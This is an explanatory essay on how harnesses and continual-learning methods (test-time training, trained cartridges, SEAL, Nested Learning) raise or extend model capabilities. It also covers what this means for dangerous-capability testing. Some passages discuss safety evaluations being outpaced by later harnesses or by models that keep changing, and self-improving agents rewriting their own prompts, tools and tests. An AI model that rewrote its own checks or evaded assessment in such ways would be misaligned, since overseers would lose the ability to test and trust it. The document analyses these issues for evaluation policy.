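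Whether a successor model still needs the harness probably depends on the kind of help the harness provides. Developers can train on thousands of documents and logs that show a general method, such as checking a draft against examples, and they have good reason to because the method is useful for so many tasks. A company's private manual won't be in the next model's training data unless the company shares it. Training also can't replace a web browser or a record of this morning's events, because these supply information that didn't exist when the model was trained. For Tarn, a successor may no longer need the advice to draft the backward step first, but it will still need the manual for any function that Tarn's makers add next month.

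### When to test for dangerous abilities

Companies and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make weapons, and usually do most of this testing before release. Anthropic, for example, had the AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design examine Fable 5.2 before it came out. If later software can raise a model's score substantially, these test results stay accurate for only a limited time. A tester who gave DeepSeek V3.2 only the direct prompt would have recorded less than a quarter of the score that Moghe and Chin eventually got.

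Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures introduced before a model reaches the dangerous level. If a score of 60% on some test would be dangerous and future harnesses might add 20 points, the measures should start at 40%. They cite Anthropic's 2023 rule, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in only 10% of attempts. This threshold is sensible for any task where a misuser can recognise success, because a model with a 10% chance per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

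Nobody knows how large the buffer should be. A small one might not cover a jump like Land's on ARC-AGI-2. A very large one would restrict many harmless models, and METR's harness comparison suggests that some abilities barely change with a different harness. Repeating the tests whenever a much better harness appears would reduce the need to guess. If a company hosts the model, it could respond to a bad result by adding restrictions. Once the weights are public or stolen, nobody can withdraw them, so the developer has to allow in advance for years of improvements by other people.

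Tests at release can also come too late, because Anthropic's own staff can use a model more powerful than the public ones for months before its release, with whatever harness they have built for it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The acceleration is clear only if the data include these more powerful internal models.

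## Can a deployed model keep learning without being replaced?

A company that wants a model to know Tarn permanently doesn't have to paste in the manual every time or wait for a successor. Several methods train a small set of numbers after a model's release, for one task, one document or a stream of new material. Researchers have tested them mostly on models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so the results show that this is possible, but not that commercial products do it.

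### Training on the task at hand

Test-time training fine-tunes a model on a task's examples just before the model attempts the task. Researchers developed it largely on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) describes one version. The software hides the output grid of one example pair and uses that pair as a practice question, with the other pairs as its examples. It does this for every pair and makes ten altered copies of each practice question by swapping colours and rotating grids, so a puzzle with three pairs yields 30 practice questions with known answers. The model trains on these before it attempts the real question, and the procedure never uses the real question's answer.

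In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) found that combining this training with the usual examples in the context worked better than using the context alone. The competition report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calls test-time training a dominant approach among entries based on language models, and notes that it effectively gives each puzzle its own variant of the model. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports 58% on the private test set, the best score at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 has since scored 93.0% on the official test with fixed weights, so the method's lead on these puzzles didn't last. Researchers still study it on small models. For example, *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) is a controlled comparison of two systems, VARC and TRM.

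The system discards the new weights after each puzzle and goes back to the original model, so nothing it learned from one puzzle helps with the next. A Tarn user could apply the method to the manual's sample programs, but would have to save the new weights or repeat the training for the next request.

### Storing a document in a trained cache

When a model reads the Tarn manual, it stores keys and values for every token, and this cache takes up a lot of memory. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a much smaller trained cache, called a cartridge. The cartridge starts as the keys and values of the document's first tokens. Training then adjusts them until the model predicts the same next words with the cartridge as it does with the text. This is a form of context distillation, which trains a system to behave without a text as it would with it.

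The difference they try to reduce is

D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the model gives a token when it has the text, and q is the probability when it has the cartridge. If the manual leads the model to give "open_chart" 0.9 and an older name 0.1, while the cartridge leads it to give 0.5 to each, D is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. Training changes only the cartridge and leaves the model's weights alone.

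How well a cartridge works depends heavily on its training text. Cartridges trained on the document itself could reproduce it almost perfectly but did badly on other questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore had the model generate question-and-answer conversations about short sections of the document, and trained cartridges on those. These worked as well as putting the full text in context and used 38.6 times less memory. The method also worked for the 484,000-token version of the Kalamang textbook, which is longer than the 128,000 tokens Llama 8B can read at once. The model's translations scored 11.0 chrF points higher with the cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context.

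They also put the document into a LoRA add-on to the weights. A cartridge of the same size scored 4.5 chrF points higher on Kalamang. As the LoRA add-on grew, the model's score on the general exam MMLU fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, while larger cartridges lowered it only to 54.3%. But a cartridge is a prefix, so the limits that Petrov and colleagues proved for prefixes apply to it. It may hold the facts about Tarn but still be unable to give the model a new way of processing a program.

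Continual learning would require adding documents one after another. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained cartridges for company reports, and the model could answer questions that needed both reports. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) tested more documents, training one cartridge for each of 20 fictional patients and asking multiple-choice questions about their records. The results were much worse, as the table of Qwen3-8B's accuracy shows.

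| How the cartridges were trained | Only the right patient's cartridge loaded | All 20 loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Each one alone | 73.6% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes alongside others, 10 active at a time | 78.9% | 56.4% |
| Sometimes alongside others, all 20 active | 79.0% | 77.8% |

The same model scored 37.5% with no records, so loading 20 separately trained cartridges was worse than loading none. Training them together solved the problem, and Hardalov and colleagues extended the method to collections of more than a million tokens. But a cartridge for next month's Tarn manual would presumably also have to be trained alongside the existing ones.

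Cartridges also lose exact figures. On questions about company accounts, the model scored 66.8% with the full text, 45.0% with cartridges 20 times smaller and 23.0% with cartridges 100 times smaller. On questions about stories and articles, the 100-fold reduction lowered the score only from 82.5% to 76.4%. Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuned models had the same weakness with numbers.

### Models that write their own training data

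Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning works better if a model first writes out what follows from the new facts. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get better at writing these implications. In the inner loop of their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. LoRA fine-tuning on this list produces an updated copy of the model, which answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the software compares several self-edits, keeps the ones that led to better answers, and fine-tunes the original model to write more like them.

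This raised accuracy on questions about the passages from 33.5% to 47.0%, though the information still came from the passages. The model's own notes were slightly better training material than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, probably because the outer loop had selected for notes that this particular model could learn from.

Zweiger and colleagues also let a model with 1 billion weights choose its own settings for test-time training, such as how to alter the practice puzzles and how long to train. The updated model solved the puzzle in 72.5% of its attempts, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% with examples in the context alone. The test used only eight puzzles, chosen because this model could solve them with the right settings. The model made five attempts at each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40.

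*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL that uses Qwen3-8B, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its harness. But both SEAL and the follow-up limit the model to writing training data and choosing training settings.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

In SEAL, training remains a separate event. Google's Nested Learning, introduced in 2025, builds it into the network. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe an ordinary transformer as having two extreme kinds of memory. Attention takes in every new token but loses everything at the end of the context, while the feed-forward layers keep what they learned in training and never change again. Nested Learning adds layers in between. A layer with period C adds up the corrections from C pieces of input and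 then applies them all at once:

θ_new = θ_old − Σ η_t g_t

Here g_t is the slope of the error for input t, as in ordinary gradient descent, and η_t is the step size. If one layer has a period of 1,000 and the next has a period of 10,000, the first changes ten times for each change in the second. The fast layer can learn Tarn's new function names within a session, while the slow one should retain whatever is repeatedly useful.

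The fast layer's next update may still erase what it has just learned. Behrouz and colleagues therefore add a "sleep" phase, which has three steps:

1. Calculate the fast layer's new weights, but don't apply them yet.
2. Add a small set of new weights to the next slower layer. Train only these, so that the model with the fast layer's new weights behaves like the model before the update.
3. Apply the update and clear the fast layer's earlier additions to make room.

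A second phase, "dreaming", resembles SEAL. The model writes training texts while randomly chosen parts of the network mix in unrelated knowledge. It then trains separate copies of itself on these texts and learns to write more like the ones that helped.

Most of the measured gain in factual knowledge came from dreaming. On questions about passages that the model could no longer see, the full method scored 48.9%, SEAL 46.7%, and the full method without dreaming 35.7%. When the model learned 200 passages at once, the scores were 46.2%, 43.2% and 36.2%, respectively. On the eight grid puzzles, the method scored 80%, which would be three more successes than SEAL in 40 attempts.

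The better evidence for the sleep phase comes from a test of forgetting. Models learned to translate Kalamang and Manchu into English, either separately or one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of its gains when it learned both in sequence. With three stages of consolidation, the Google model nearly matched its scores from learning each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning and cartridges each did worse than plain context on at least one language. But two languages are a very short sequence compared with years of use, and the largest models tested had 8 billion weights.

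### Is there a ceiling for frozen weights?

These methods change the weights or, with cartridges, add trained numbers beside them. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a theoretical reason why changing the weights might be necessary in the long run. They describe a self-improving coding agent as a pair (W, C). W stands for its frozen weights, and C for everything it can rewrite, including prompts, tools, retrieval and tests. A program has a quality V between 0 and 1, and η_t is the average gain in round t of revision. If the agent can't reach any program better than B, then

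η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

where V₀ is the starting quality. An agent that starts at 0.4 with a limit of 0.7 can gain 0.3 in total, however many rounds it runs, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

The argument then relies on two assumptions. The first is that an agent can make better programs reachable by rewriting C. For instance, it might write a script that isolates an unreliable test, which could let it check repairs it couldn't check before. The second is that each set of weights has a highest quality V*(W) that no harness built by the model can exceed. An agent with frozen weights might therefore improve in sudden jumps, but it would eventually level off at or below V*(W). This limit doesn't apply to test-time training and SEAL because they change W.

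The limit covers only harnesses that the model can build for itself. It excludes harnesses that people designed, such as Tycho, and those that Opus 4.7 built for GPT-5.4-mini. If anyone could build the harness, the limit would no longer describe the weights alone.

The ceiling also depends on how long the harness may run. A model could write a loop that generates every possible program, shortest first, and runs each one against the tests. Given unlimited time, this loop would find a program that passes if one exists. Every model able to write the loop would then have the same ceiling on tasks with tests, however weak it was otherwise. V*(W) therefore distinguishes a strong model from a weak one only if we fix an inference compute budget, and a larger budget can then raise the ceiling without new weights.

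Outside information can raise it too. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues count retrieval as part of C, but the agent doesn't create the documents it retrieves. If Tarn's makers add a function for ferry crossings on Tuesday and publish its name, the best program the agent can write improves that day, with the same weights and harness code. Defining V*(W) to cover every document anyone might ever write wouldn't solve this, because those documents include the finished program. The claim is therefore useful only when the available information is fixed, but a deployed agent keeps receiving more.

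Allowing a model's weights to change doesn't guarantee endless improvement either. If the maximum score on a task is 1, retraining can't raise a model's score above that, so continued improvement would require new and harder tasks. Repeated updates can also harm performance. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that SEAL did worse on earlier tasks as its self-edits accumulated.

The data from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are consistent with a ceiling on how far a frozen model can improve, but don't establish one. When Claude Sonnet revised its repairs to 55 software problems, the average gain fell from 0.156 in the first revision to 0.068 in the second and 0.029 in the third. Some of this decline is automatic, because a repair that already solves its problem can't improve further. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of changed code also tended to shrink from one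 saved version to the next, but 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools show the same pattern. The researchers propose a better experiment, not yet run, that would give one frozen model increasingly powerful tools and record whether it could solve new problems or only solve the same ones sooner.

### The dispute over learning on the job

Patel thinks human employees are valuable largely because they keep learning on the job, which current models don't do from one session to the next. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that larger language models won't fix this, and that a system able to learn continually from experience wouldn't need a separate training phase.

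Amodei expects long contexts to provide much of a deployed model's continued learning, but he agrees with Patel that current models learn less from experience than people do. They disagree about how much that limits the models' usefulness.

The newer methods weaken one of Patel's objections, since a cartridge or a LoRA add-on can survive the end of a session. They don't answer his saxophone example, because Eyuboglu and colleagues showed only that a model can retain a document, not that it gets better at a job through months of practice. Amodei's position also has a gap, because a longer context helps only if the model applies what is in it. The best models in CL-bench's published comparisons still fail most of the tasks, even though the documents fit easily in context.

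A fair experiment would give copies of one model the same job for several months. One copy would keep its experience as text, another would compress it into cartridges, and a third would update its weights. If the third did clearly better on new tasks in that job, and the others couldn't catch up even with better notes or more computation, the result would strongly support Patel and Sutton's view.

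### Why public models stay fixed

No widely used frontier model is publicly known to update its weights continuously from its conversations. *The sleep framework*, a Google Research post by Behrouz and Mirrokni dated 27 October 2026, still describes deployed language models as "largely static". A company may train a later version on saved conversations, but what the model learns from them reaches users only through a new release.

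Forgetting is the most obvious obstacle. A layer that updates every 1,000 tokens updates 1,000 times per million tokens, and small losses of old knowledge could add up. Behrouz and colleagues protect old knowledge by giving each sleep phase fresh weights. They suggest building these weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed, but the reserve eventually runs out.

Training for each user would also take a lot of computing power. Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips to train one cartridge, or four chip-hours, with software they hadn't optimised. At that rate, training a new cartridge every night for each of a million users would occupy about 170,000 chips around the clock, even for a model with only 8 billion weights. A single set of weights that learned from everyone would avoid the separate training runs, but one customer's private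 details could then appear in another customer's answers, and anyone could try to teach the model something false.

Testing a model that never stops changing is harder still. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Google DeepMind's safety framework ties new assessments to the completion of a post-training run, while Anthropic's ties them to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. A model that learned from every conversation would have no finished run to test, and within days it might behave differently from the version that testers approved. The company would have to repeat its tests after updates and keep old versions in case it needed to restore them. Cartridges make this easier, because removing one restores exactly the model that the testers examined.
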